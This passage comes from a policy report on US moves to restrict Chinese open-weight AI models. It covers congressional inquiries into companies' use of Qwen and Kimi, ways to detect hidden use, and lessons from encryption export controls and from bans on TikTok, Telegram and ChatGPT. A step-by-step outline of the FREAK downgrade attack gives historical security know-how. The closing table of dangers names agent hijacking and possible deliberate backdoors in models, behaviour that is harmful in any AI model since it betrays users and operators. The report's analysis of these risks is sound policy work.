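The committees began in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere. According to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026), the letters asked which Chinese-built systems the companies used, why they had chosen them, and what they had discussed with the developers. The committees also asked for in-person briefings from the employees involved in these decisions. They sent DoorDash a similar letter in late July, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff.

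The answers were detailed. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American providers' servers. One is part of an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. It also reports that DoorDash had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers and put 25 Chinese model families into "non-trivial" use.

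DoorDash defined "non-trivial" as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. At $1.20 per million tokens, the price of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, $5,000 would buy about 4 billion tokens. A lot of use could therefore fall below this threshold, and another company might choose a different one. If a law required companies to report their "use" of Chinese models without setting a threshold, their reports would not be comparable.

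The committees found the use of Chinese models hard to track because a company can download the weights without dealing commercially with the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, had paid no Chinese developer. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that spending figures can therefore reveal little about how common the models are. The report says Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on the leading hub over the previous year, but a download count can't show which companies used the files or whether they kept them.

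The inquiry is better evidence about how companies use Chinese models than about how to find hidden use. Fynn had already exposed Anysphere, and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said publicly in October 2025 that Airbnb relied heavily on Qwen, so the committees knew where to send at least two of their three letters. They describe the companies as illustrative, and Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of them had broken the law. Companies are likely to be more willing to disclose their use of these models while it is lawful than they would be under a ban.

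One group of the report's recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a standard for documenting where models come from and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) among the report's twelve proposals. The chairmen would also bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

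These two record-keeping measures would help people who buy AI products. Under a mandatory AIBOM, Anysphere would have had to name Kimi K2.5 to its customers or give them a false document. Airbnb, by contrast, uses Qwen itself and doesn't sell software, so it would have no buyer to give an AIBOM to, and a traveller who contacts its support service would not learn that it uses Qwen.

### The plan to make companies disclose

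The administration has considered requiring US companies that use Chinese AI models, as Airbnb does, to disclose this on their websites. Reuters reported the plan on November 18, 2026, in an article that The Jerusalem Post ran as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, and three unnamed sources described it as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal regulation. It still described the plan as under consideration two days later, in an article that The Jerusalem Post ran as *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

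Such notices might resemble Airbnb's response. The company said that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it used a limited number of Chinese models through approved American providers. That may be accurate, but a reader could not tell from it that a Qwen model summarises a quarter of a million cases a day.

An earlier American law used much the same method for minerals. In 2010 Congress required companies to investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups profited from mining, and to publish the results. The Government Accountability Office estimated that about two thirds of companies could not determine the country of origin in the first filings, in 2014. A federal appeals court also held that the government could not make companies state on their websites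 that their products had "not been found to be" free of conflict minerals, because this forced them to criticise themselves. A statement that a company uses Qwen is more factual and might survive a similar challenge. But Reuters called the idea a "name and shame" campaign, and if officials described it that way in public, lawyers challenging the requirement would quote them.

The minerals law also shows that a duty to disclose can spread far through suppliers. If an insurer's programmers write code with Composer 2, the insurer is using a derivative of a Chinese model. Nobody has yet published the definition that would determine whether the insurer must disclose this on its website.

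### How hidden use comes to light

A company that breaks a ban will not declare it, so officials need some other way to find out.

An audit can reveal more than records or declarations. An auditor with access to a company's network can search its storage for very large files in the usual formats for weights, check their hashes against a list of banned models, and compare the weights directly when the hashes don't match. Most of the expense is the auditor's time and the work of confirming that the company has disclosed every server. The Pentagon's experience with cybersecurity rules is a fair guide. For years it relied on contractors' own assurances, but it found that many were not meeting the requirements, and in November 2025 it began phasing in outside assessments for those with sensitive information. It estimated the cost at roughly $100,000 over three years for a small company. The government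 can require such assessments of contractors as a condition of payment, but to require them of private companies in general it would need a new law and a great many auditors.

Demanding documents is cheaper for the government because companies do most of the work of collecting them. The ICTS rules let the Commerce Department require records and issue subpoenas, which would carry more force than the committees' letters. A subpoena to a hosting provider could produce a list of every customer for a given model. Officials must already suspect a company that hosts its own models before they can send it a subpoena, and a company that keeps no record of its models has little to hand over.

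Whistleblowers can give investigators reason to suspect a violation. They are probably the best source on a server with no outside connection, because somebody had to install the weights and other employees may use them every day. The False Claims Act gives employees of government contractors a strong financial reason to come forward. Elsewhere the reward is less certain. A Treasury programme pays for tips about some violations of IEEPA, the emergency powers act behind the ICTS rules, but it was designed for sanctions and money laundering cases, and nobody has tested it on a breach of the ICTS rules. Employees can also report only what they know, and in a large company the people who use an internal assistant may not know which model it runs on.

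Accidental exposure costs the government nothing, but it mostly catches companies that are careless or have no strong reason to hide. It revealed the Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's Pangu code. It also caught Cursor, whose maker, Anysphere, risked only embarrassment in March 2026 and left "kimi" in a file name. A company facing a large fine would rename the file. If only two engineers had handled the weights, the government would depend on one of them to report the company.

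## What the bans on encryption software achieved

Until 2000 the American government treated strong encryption software much like weapons and required a licence to export it. Like published weights, the software was a file that people could copy for free and run without its author's help, so its history is a rough test of what a ban on such a file can achieve.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message that Netscape's web browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key, taking eight days to try keys on about 120 computers. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* says that products with keys longer than 40 bits were on the State Department's Munitions List. In late 1996 the Clinton administration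 moved control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, which allowed exports of up to 56 bits if the manufacturer planned to add "recovery" features that would let officials obtain the keys.

These rules covered exports only. *Basic Principles of Current National Cryptography Policy*, a summary of the administration's position, says the administration did not want to restrict Americans' own use of encryption. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes delaying the spread of strong encryption around the world as one main purpose of the controls. They could achieve that delay even if some copies reached other countries.

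### How PGP got out

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). In June 1991 he gave it to some friends, who put it on the internet. The Senate was considering a resolution that makers of communications equipment should give the government a way to read messages, and Zimmermann wanted people to have PGP before such software became illegal. PGP soon spread abroad. Zimmermann (2021) wrote in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* that he had wanted this too, but couldn't say so at the time because it would have helped a prosecutor prove intent.

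The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years. In January 1996 prosecutors closed the case without charging anyone and refused to give a reason. In a *News Release* (Dubois, 1996), his lawyer guessed that they might have feared a ruling that posting software on an American site wasn't an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. The lawyer also warned that exporting encryption was still illegal. Zimmermann thought the investigation had made PGP more popular by attracting press attention. That is plausible, but he had no figures for how much difference it made.

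MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a $55 book, in a typeface that scanners could read. According to the *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, written for Bernstein's lawsuit, the publisher asked the State Department in January 1995 to confirm that the book needed no export licence. MIT Press got no answer and published the book in March. Zimmermann heard informally that the agencies involved could not agree. Officials had already allowed exports of another book containing encryption code, but when the engineer Phil Karn asked to export essentially the same code on a floppy disk, they classed the disk as a defence article.

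Activists used this loophole in 1997 for version 5 of PGP. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* describes how Ståle Schumacher and others bought the source code in 12 volumes, 6,000 pages in all, and took it to Norway to scan. About 80 volunteers corrected the scanning errors, and they had a working program by mid-August, according to *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997). But someone had already put a copy of the American version on a Dutch server, presumably in breach of the rules. The controls gave law-abiding activists two months of extra work and did little to slow down anyone else.

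On January 14, 2000, the Commerce Department relaxed most of the controls. Diffie and Landau write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that the computer industry saw the new rules as a victory. The government still reviewed products before sale, required reports on exports, and kept the power to examine sales to foreign governments and armies, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

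### France restricted use at home

France is a closer precedent for a use ban, because its rules applied to people inside the country. Under a 1990 law, anyone who wanted to encrypt messages to keep them secret generally needed the government's permission. A 1996 law let people use strong encryption if they left their keys with an approved third party, and in 1998 the government let people use keys of up to 40 bits without permission. In January 1999, Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that the limit would rise to 128 bits, and decrees raised it that March. In 2004, parliament removed the remaining restrictions on use.

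This was unusual for a democracy. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by a coalition of civil-liberties groups, found strong domestic controls on encryption in only a few countries, most of which had little respect for human rights.

Large software companies obeyed the French rules. Lotus, for example, made a separate French edition of its Notes office software with weaker encryption. A government can therefore keep strong encryption out of ordinary commercial products. There is much less evidence about whether individuals obeyed. Anyone in France with an internet connection could download PGP, and prosecutions of private users seem to have been rare, if there were any. Nobody appears to have counted how many people broke the law by using it at home.

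Jospin's government gave up the limit largely because French companies and citizens needed to protect their own communications. Officials enforcing a ban on weights might face similar pressure from companies that want the models for security work.

### Counting foreign products

Researchers measured the supply of encryption outside the United States. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), by Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues at George Washington University and the company Network Associates, updated an earlier survey by searching the web and asking on mailing lists for reports. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), by Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, repeated the survey.

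| Date of survey | Products from outside the US | From Britain | From Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 656 | 119 | 76 |
| May 1999 | 805 | 139 | 104 |
| February 2016 | 546 | 54 | 112 |

The 805 products in the 1999 survey came from 35 countries. Six of those countries, including Estonia and South Korea, had not been in the 1997 survey. At least 167 of the products used strong methods such as Triple DES or the Swiss cipher IDEA. Hoffman and colleagues bought or downloaded some foreign products over the years and judged their average quality comparable to that of American ones. An industry coalition called Americans for Computer Privacy paid for part of the survey, and Network Associates then owned PGP, so both had an interest in showing that the controls were useless, but readers could check the list of products themselves.

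In 2016 Schneier and colleagues found 865 encryption products in 55 countries, including the United States. Of the 546 foreign products, 44 percent were free. The researchers think the number of foreign products had fallen because the internet made it easier to get any product from anywhere. They regard their totals as lower bounds, and they judged the products' quality from marketing material.

Schneier and colleagues used their survey to argue against a new proposal to make American companies build in a way for the police to read encrypted data. They argue that criminals could easily switch to a foreign product. They give the example of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program whose anonymous developers abandoned it in 2014. People in France, Germany and Tanzania kept separate versions going. Shutting down one version would have left two others, and a government would have a similar problem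 with derivatives of Qwen.

Both surveys counted products rather than users, so a German program with fifty customers counted as much as Netscape's browser. The surveys show that a determined person could get strong encryption despite the American controls, but not that most people did.

### What the controls delayed

Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and in the 1990s much of that software was American. Hoffman and colleagues summarise a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which found that American companies still dominated the world software market. It also found that the controls may have discouraged these companies from improving security in general-purpose products.

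Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. Many Americans ended up with the weaker version because it was easier to download. Lotus used 64-bit keys in the international edition of Notes from 1996, but only after agreeing to give the NSA 24 bits of each key, which left the agency only 40 bits to break.

A business with enough money could buy stronger encryption separately. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in the Netscape or Microsoft browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market, according to a report by advisers to the US government that Hoffman and colleagues reproduce. The controls gave a foreign competitor an opening but did not keep strong encryption from the banks. Ordinary customers of other websites had no similar company to add the protection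 for them.

It is hard to say how long the controls delayed the general use of strong encryption, because adoption was also slow after 2000. In a 1999 experiment, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with PGP, and only a third succeeded. The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections did not reach half until about 2017. Cost and inconvenience evidently slowed adoption too. But the controls probably had some effect, since companies built weaker products to comply with them. Even a few years' delay may have been valuable to an intelligence agency that wanted to read foreign messages.

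### Weak encryption that outlived the rules

The controls also created a security problem that outlasted them. SSL and its successor TLS, which protect connections to websites, included "export-grade" options with deliberately short keys. A later version of TLS omitted these options, but many programmers kept the old code so that their software would still work with old systems.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which used this code. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, explain how it works:

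1. A browser asks a website for a normal, strong connection using RSA, a common encryption method.
2. An attacker who controls part of the network between them changes the request to ask for export-grade RSA.
3. If the website still supports that option, it sends a 512-bit key, signed with its genuine certificate.
4. Because of a programming error, the browser accepts the short key even though it never asked for one.
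5. The attacker breaks the key by factoring it, which takes hours on rented computers, and can then impersonate the website.

Many servers reused the same short key for days, so an attacker could break it in advance. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) puts the cost at about $100.

Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) reports, from daily scans, that 36.7 percent of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade RSA on the day the attack was announced. The share fell to 6.5 percent within about a week and, by Adrian's figures, to 1.8 percent a year later.

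A second attack, Logjam, followed in May 2015. It exploited the export-grade version of Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key over an open connection. The method relies on a large prime number, which the export rules limited to 512 bits. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that most of the computation needed to break it depends only on the prime, and that 92 percent of the vulnerable sites used one of two primes. After a week of computing for each prime, the researchers could break a connection in about 70 seconds. The attack worked on 8.4 percent of the million most popular websites in 2015. Unlike FREAK, it needed no programming error in the browser, because the server's signature did not cover which strength of encryption the server had chosen.

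Nobody knows how often criminals or spies used these attacks. The export rules were only part of the cause, since programmers had 15 years to remove the old options. But Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before the designers wrote SSL version 3 in 1996.

A ban on weights would have no exact equivalent of this problem, because it would not require anyone to build a weaker product. The closest equivalent would be a rule that let providers host Chinese models only after altering them. If the alterations introduced flaws, these could remain in products long after the rule ended.

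### How well the comparison fits model weights

In the Atlantic Council article, Schnapper-Casteras cites encryption in the 1990s as an example of Washington treating a technology itself as the threat and moving too early to prohibit it. He notes that this never led to an outright ban. The comparison is useful, but model weights differ from encryption software in several ways that affect enforcement.

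A good programmer can write an encryption program from a published description, so other people could have replaced PGP even if officials had deleted every copy. Robert Morris Sr., who had retired from the NSA, told Zimmermann in 2004 that the agency had worried people would learn how to write such software from PGP's source code. People can't learn how to train a model comparable to Kimi K3 from its weights, and training one is expensive. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for V3, the model from which it made R1, cost $5.6 million in computing, not counting earlier research and experiments, and K3 is about four times as large as V3.

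The cost of rebuilding a model helps a government control it before its release. If Moonshot kept its next model private, volunteers could not afford to build a replacement. Once the weights are public, the cost hardly matters because people can copy them. It would matter again a few years later, when users of a banned model wanted a better one. Volunteers around the world improved PGP after its release, but Kimi's users would depend on a handful of companies for its successors. Those companies are in China and could go on publishing despite an American ban.

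The size of the largest models also makes a ban easier to enforce. PGP ran on ordinary personal computers, while Kimi K3 needs a server that few organisations own. Nobody could repeat the Norwegian scanning project with K3, because its weights, printed as text at 4,000 characters a page, would fill about 780 million pages. But the weights fit on a pocket-sized drive, and models small enough for a laptop are about as easy to share as PGP was.

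The American export controls on encryption targeted foreigners, over whom Washington had no authority once a copy had left the country. A ban on weights would target Americans, whom the government can fine or prosecute, but officials would have to find violations inside private companies and homes, which the export rules never required. In the 1990s, the government could also hold back encryption products all over the world by regulating the American companies that made them, but it has no such power over the developers of Qwen and Kimi.

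Secret use of model weights is harder to detect than secret use of encryption software. An encrypted email has to cross a network, and a PGP message starts with a line that identifies it, so French officials could in principle have spotted one. A model on a company's own server doesn't have to send anything outside the company. Encryption is also little use to people whose correspondents don't have it, so keeping it out of popular software reduced its value even to people with PGP. Kimi is useful to a company that runs it secretly even if nobody else has it, and the company may benefit if its competitors obey the ban.

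On the other hand, most companies would have less reason to break a ban on weights. A foreign customer in 1997 usually could not get strong encryption from an American software company. An American company that runs Qwen can lawfully switch to an American model, and for many uses it would lose only some money and the time it takes to switch.

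## What bans on apps and chatbots achieved

Since 2017 several governments have cut off, or tried to cut off, access to an app or chatbot that millions of people were already using. In that respect these cases are closer to a ban on a popular AI model than the encryption rules were. Researchers could also compare people's behaviour before and after the restrictions.

When recorded use of a banned app falls, some of the missing users have given up that sort of app, some have moved to a lawful rival, and some still use the banned app without being counted. Suppose trackers count 100 users of a short-video app before a ban and 20 afterwards. If 15 of the other 80 get in through a VPN, so that trackers count them in another country, total use has fallen by 65 percent rather than 80. If another 60 have moved to a rival, only 5 have stopped using such apps altogether. This result would largely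 satisfy a government that objects to the app's owner, but it would achieve almost nothing for one that objects to short videos.

### India's ban on TikTok

On June 29, 2020, two weeks after a deadly clash on the border with China, India's technology ministry blocked 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok. The government's announcement, *Government of India Bans 59 mobile apps* (PIB, 2020), cites reports that some apps were secretly sending users' data to servers abroad. India was TikTok's largest market, with more than 200 million users, according to the South China Morning Post's *India’s TikTok ban threatens China’s rise as a global tech power*. By November the government had banned 220 apps, and in January 2021 it made the ban on the original 59 permanent, according to S&P Global.

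Apple and Google removed the apps from their Indian stores. The government also ordered internet providers to block them, according to the South China Morning Post's *By forcing internet providers to block Chinese apps*. But *Out in the Open*, a study by Gosain, Singh and colleagues, found no such blocking at four providers that together serve more than 95 percent of Indian customers. Of the 220 apps, 60 no longer existed anywhere. The researchers got the other 160 from outside the Indian stores, and 136 of them worked normally once installed.

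The remaining 24 apps did not work because their publishers refused to serve Indians. TikTok checked the user's internet address and the country code on the phone's SIM card, so Indians had to use a VPN and remove the SIM card to use the app. *App Servers not ISPs are Blocking App Usage in India*, a shorter article by Gosain, suggests that publishers obeyed because they hoped the ban would be temporary. They continued blocking Indians after the ban became permanent, and Gosain could not establish why.

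Probably few Indians still use TikTok, since the company itself turns them away, but nobody seems to have counted. There is much better evidence about where TikTok's users went. One Indian rival said it gained 22 million users in 48 hours (The Express Tribune's *Indian video-sharing apps surge in popularity on TikTok ban* (2020)). The local apps' advantage didn't last. In the first year Indians posted about 6 million short videos a day on Instagram's Reels and 2.5 million on the Indian app Moj, according to The Star's *India’s influencers still struggle years after TikTok ban* (2024). Most of the Indian substitutes eventually folded, and India is now the biggest market for both Instagram and YouTube, Time reports. The ban removed a Chinese company from the market, and much of its audience moved to two American ones.

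Nepal banned TikTok from November 2023 to August 2024 and relied on internet providers to block it. In a survey in *Regulating Social Media* (2025), users said they had found ways to keep using the app. They also reported spending more time on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, and hardly reducing their overall use of social media. People may misremember or misreport their use, but the survey suggests that the same person can both keep using a banned app and spend more time on its rivals.

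### Russia's failure to block Telegram

In April 2018 a Moscow court ordered a block on the messaging app Telegram, which had refused to give users' encryption keys to the security service. Russia's communications regulator told internet providers to block the addresses of Telegram's servers. Telegram moved to new addresses rented from Amazon and Google, and automatically notified users' phones of each change. The regulator then blocked those companies' addresses in bulk, nearly 20 million at the peak, which disrupted unrelated shops, games and other services. Apple and Google left the app in their Russian stores.

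Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, said in June 2020 that at least 30 million of the app's 400 million monthly users were in Russia, and that it had grown about as fast there as elsewhere. Telegram had 200 million users worldwide in early 2018, which implies that Russian use roughly doubled during the ban. These are the company's own figures, but the government had few grounds to dispute them because its own agencies were running Telegram channels. The regulator lifted the block in June 2020.

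Most Russians didn't need a VPN to use Telegram in 2018, because the app had built-in ways around the block. This depended on the company's willingness to resist the ban and on the crudeness of the government's filters. Russia has since required internet providers to install equipment that can recognise particular kinds of traffic, and in August 2025 it began restricting voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp. The failed 2018 block is therefore weak evidence about what Russia could block today.

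Ukraine had more success with VKontakte, a Russian social network that it ordered internet providers to block in May 2017. The political scientist Yevgeniy Golovchenko studied activity on the network itself and found that it fell sharply, even among people with pro-Russian views who could easily have used a VPN. The inconvenience apparently deterred many of them.

### The TikTok shutdown in the United States

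The law on TikTok's ownership, which the Supreme Court upheld, made American app stores and hosting companies liable for penalties of up to $5,000 per user if they supplied the app from January 19, 2025. TikTok switched off its American service late the evening before. Tomé reports in *The fall and rise of TikTok (traffic)*, using data from the internet company Cloudflare, that devices in the United States looked up the addresses of TikTok's domains as much as 85 percent less often than in the previous week.

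Service began to return after 14 hours, once President-elect Donald Trump had assured TikTok's suppliers that they would face no penalties. Domain lookups were 7 percent below normal by January 21 and back to normal by the end of the month (PYMNTS's *TikTok Traffic Ramps Back Up as Creators Look Elsewhere*). The current version of *Does TikTok Promote or Cannibalize Music Streaming?* (2024) cites an average of about 30 percent below normal for the first week, which suggests a slower recovery. Both figures measure lookups rather than people, and a phone can look up a domain without its owner opening the app.

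Some TikTok users tried RedNote, another Chinese app. Cloudflare recorded 291 percent more traffic to a group of TikTok alternatives, led by RedNote, on January 19 than a week earlier, but the surge faded once TikTok was back. A ban that named only DeepSeek could similarly lead users to switch to Qwen or Kimi, which are also Chinese.

Advertisers also shifted spending to Meta's platforms during the TikTok outage. Donati and Fong (2025), in *The cost of banning TikTok*, compared advertising in the United States with other countries and found that spending on Meta's platforms rose by 22.4 percent and the price of an ad by 12.1 percent, without a corresponding rise in the number of times people saw the ads. The shift in demand was three times as large among larger advertisers, so Donati and Fong conclude that smaller businesses would find TikTok harder to replace.

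Once in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, then extended the pause several times. TikTok was out of the app stores for 24 days, according to the data company Sensor Tower, but people who already had the app could keep using it. In January 2026 a joint venture took over the American business. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took 15 percent each, and ByteDance kept just under 20 percent. Daily American users dipped from a typical 92 million to between 86 and 88 million, then passed 90 million again, according to Similarweb estimates reported in Dataconomy (2026). Dataconomy attributes the dip to a data centre outage and worries about a new privacy policy.

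The law therefore changed who controlled TikTok, but the app lost very few users. The government could press for a sale because ByteDance had a valuable American business to lose. Moonshot could sell its American contracts for Kimi K3, but the buyer would not gain control of the copies already on other people's servers.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI then closed ChatGPT to users in Italy, and it restored the service on April 28 after responding to the authority's concerns. Economists used the four weeks to study what programmers do when they suddenly lose a chatbot. They compared activity on GitHub in Italy and in nearby countries:

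effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all the countries at once, such as the approach of Easter.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported results within three weeks of the order. It followed more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing finished software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of about 2.4 percent. This drop, widely repeated as the finding that output fell by half, lasted two working days. The study found no significant change in broader measures of activity or among users who listed no organisation.

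Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that version with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which added Spain and covered more than 36,000 users over four working days before the order and four after. They found no significant overall effect on output, though Italians closed fewer reports of bugs and other problems. Less experienced programmers produced slightly more without ChatGPT, perhaps because they spent less time on its mistakes.

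Both versions also cover workarounds. Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose by 52.2 points on a 100-point index on the first working day, and by an average of 20.6 points over the week. Ordinary use of Tor, a free network that hides where its users are, hardly changed, but the number of Italians using its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9 percent. Some people were therefore looking for a way in, but the researchers couldn't tell what share of ChatGPT's Italian users found one, because they had no daily data on VPN use and someone who searches for a VPN may never install it. Many employers also forbid VPNs on office computers.

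A newer study suggests that many programmers did lose access. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it. Productivity in Italy, measured by new projects and code contributions, fell by 6.4 percent, and programmers took up fewer new programming languages. Output would probably not have fallen if everyone had got round the block. Any workarounds would make the measured effect smaller than the true effect of losing ChatGPT, but the researchers think the difference was small.

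The two teams disagree about beginners, who Bonabi and colleagues found were more productive with ChatGPT. The longer study is the better guide to a lasting ban, since four days is a short time in a software project. But neither team observed anyone using ChatGPT, which was then four months old. A similar block would probably reduce output less today, because a programmer who lost one chatbot could quickly switch to several others.

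### ChatGPT where OpenAI does not offer it

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. Early users needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) tested whether these restrictions kept scientists from using it.

Early ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve", which the researchers used to detect its writing. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, and trained a program to tell the polished versions from the originals. They then ran the program on preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal accepts them. By August 2023, it flagged about 22 percent of abstracts from China and 11 percent of those from countries with legal access to ChatGPT.

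In the ten weeks before February 6, 2023, when ChatGPT was the only major chatbot open to the public, the researchers found no significant difference in use between countries with and without access. Over the whole period to March 2024, use was higher in the countries without access, by 7.9 percentage points in biology and medicine and by 2.2 points in a group of other sciences.

Chinese scientists may have had more use for a tool that polishes English. To allow for this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still 2.2 points higher where OpenAI did not offer the service. This comparison reduces the problem, but researchers in China and South Korea may differ in other ways, such as how strongly their universities reward papers in English. From September 2023 Chinese users could also lawfully use Baidu's Ernie Bot, and the program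 may have misclassified text written with it as ChatGPT's. There is good evidence that many scientists got round the restriction, but much weaker evidence that the restriction had no effect. Scientists may also be better than most people at finding workarounds.

The study locates scientists by the addresses on their papers, which a VPN does not change, whereas traffic counts would place a scientist in Shanghai who uses a VPN in Singapore in the wrong country. The study could not observe the workarounds directly, but it describes an open trade in accounts, foreign phone numbers and relay servers. These users were mostly breaking a company's terms of service and risked losing an account, so the result is weak evidence of how people would behave if they faced a fine. OpenAI also tightened its controls in July 2024, after the period the study covers.

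### The DeepSeek app in 2025

DeepSeek's app became popular around the world in late January 2025, and regulators reacted within days. Italy's data protection authority, which had acted against ChatGPT, blocked DeepSeek from processing Italians' data (Fortune, 2025) and doesn't appear to have withdrawn the order. Australia and Taiwan banned the app on government devices (Silicon UK's *South Korea Suspends DeepSeek From App Stores*), and several American states did the same. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, which obliged them to consider removing it in Germany.

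South Korea's case is the most detailed. DeepSeek's app had about 1.2 million users there in late January, second only to ChatGPT among chatbots (The Express Tribune's *South Korea halts new downloads of DeepSeek over privacy concerns*). New downloads stopped on February 15, after DeepSeek admitted it had neglected some of the country's privacy rules. The website remained open (The Sun Malaysia's *New downloads of DeepSeek suspended in South Korea, data protection agency says*), and the app still worked for people who already had it. The regulator could only advise them not to enter personal information. It later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data and prompts abroad without permission. The app returned to stores in late April, about two months after downloads were suspended (The Star's *DeepSeek on the app market again after freeze*, 2025).

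The app was losing users before the suspension, so the suspension should not be credited with the whole decline. Korean press reports put the app's daily users at about 190,000 on January 28 and about 75,000 a week later, before the regulator had acted. Curiosity was wearing off, and ministries and companies were already blocking the app on their own networks. To measure the suspension's effect, a researcher would need to know how fast use would have fallen without it.

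None of these orders removed R1's weights from circulation. DeepSeek had published them on January 20, and a company in Seoul or Milan could still download them while the app was out of the stores. By the end of January, Microsoft and Perplexity were also offering R1 from their own servers. These services were lawful substitutes for the app, and regulators concerned about personal data could reasonably regard a switch to them as a success.

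Mullin's 2026 order covers products built with DeepSeek's technology, but only in federal civilian agencies. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that such products are hard to track even there.

### Why an app is easier to ban than a file

An app needs other companies every day, and a government can put pressure on each of them.

| What the product needs | TikTok or the DeepSeek app | Downloaded weights |
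|---|---|---|
| A source | Apple's and Google's stores, for most people | Any hub, mirror or colleague with a copy |
| Updates | Old versions become insecure and eventually stop working | None |
| Payments | Advertisers or subscribers, who pay through ordinary companies | None for a free download, though a licence may require them from large providers |
| Live servers | The developer's, which can refuse a whole country | The user's own |
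| Other users | Social apps lose value as friends leave | None |

Whether an app ban worked depended mostly on whether the app's servers kept accepting users in the country. In India, 136 apps went on working after the stores had removed them, while TikTok stopped because its own servers blocked users there. Telegram kept serving users in Russia, and the ban there failed even though the state had ordered every internet provider to help enforce it. Removing an app from the stores works more slowly, by keeping out new users and cutting off updates, much as the Kaspersky order did with antivirus software. Neither store removal nor blocking users at the server would affect a downloaded copy of R1.

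A hosting provider's service resembles an app in most of these respects, so the Indian and American experience with TikTok is a fair guide to what a hosting ban could do. Most customers would probably switch to the most convenient lawful model rather than go to much trouble to keep the one they had. The cases are much weaker evidence about companies that run the weights themselves.

Users of banned weights would also be harder to count. The traffic data that trackers used for TikTok would make a ban on weights look more successful than it was, because a company that stopped buying Kimi K3 from a provider and began running its own copy would disappear from the data. Bao and colleagues' method might do better, since a model's style can show in published text wherever the model runs. It could estimate how common a banned model was without identifying its users. But their program mistakenly flagged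 between 2 and 4.5 percent of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, so it could easily miss a model that only one writer in a hundred used. It also could not detect a model used to sort invoices or write private code.

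## Whether a ban would make users and the public safer

People who want to restrict Chinese models say the models may send data to China, be vulnerable to manipulation by attackers, write insecure code, contain backdoors, spread Beijing's views, make American companies dependent on them and help criminals. Researchers have demonstrated some of these dangers and only suspect others. How much a ban would reduce each danger depends largely on whether the danger comes from the weights or from the company that runs them.

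| Alleged danger | Evidence so far | Present in a self-hosted copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent to China | Demonstrated for DeepSeek's app | No |
| Hijacked agents | Demonstrated in tests of some models | Yes |
| Less secure code after political words | Demonstrated for R1 in one study | Yes |
| Deliberate backdoor | Suspected | It would be |
| Political slant | Demonstrated | Yes |
| Dependence on Chinese developers | A forecast | Only for later models |
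| Use by criminals | Demonstrated in tests and in real attacks | Yes |

### Data sent to China

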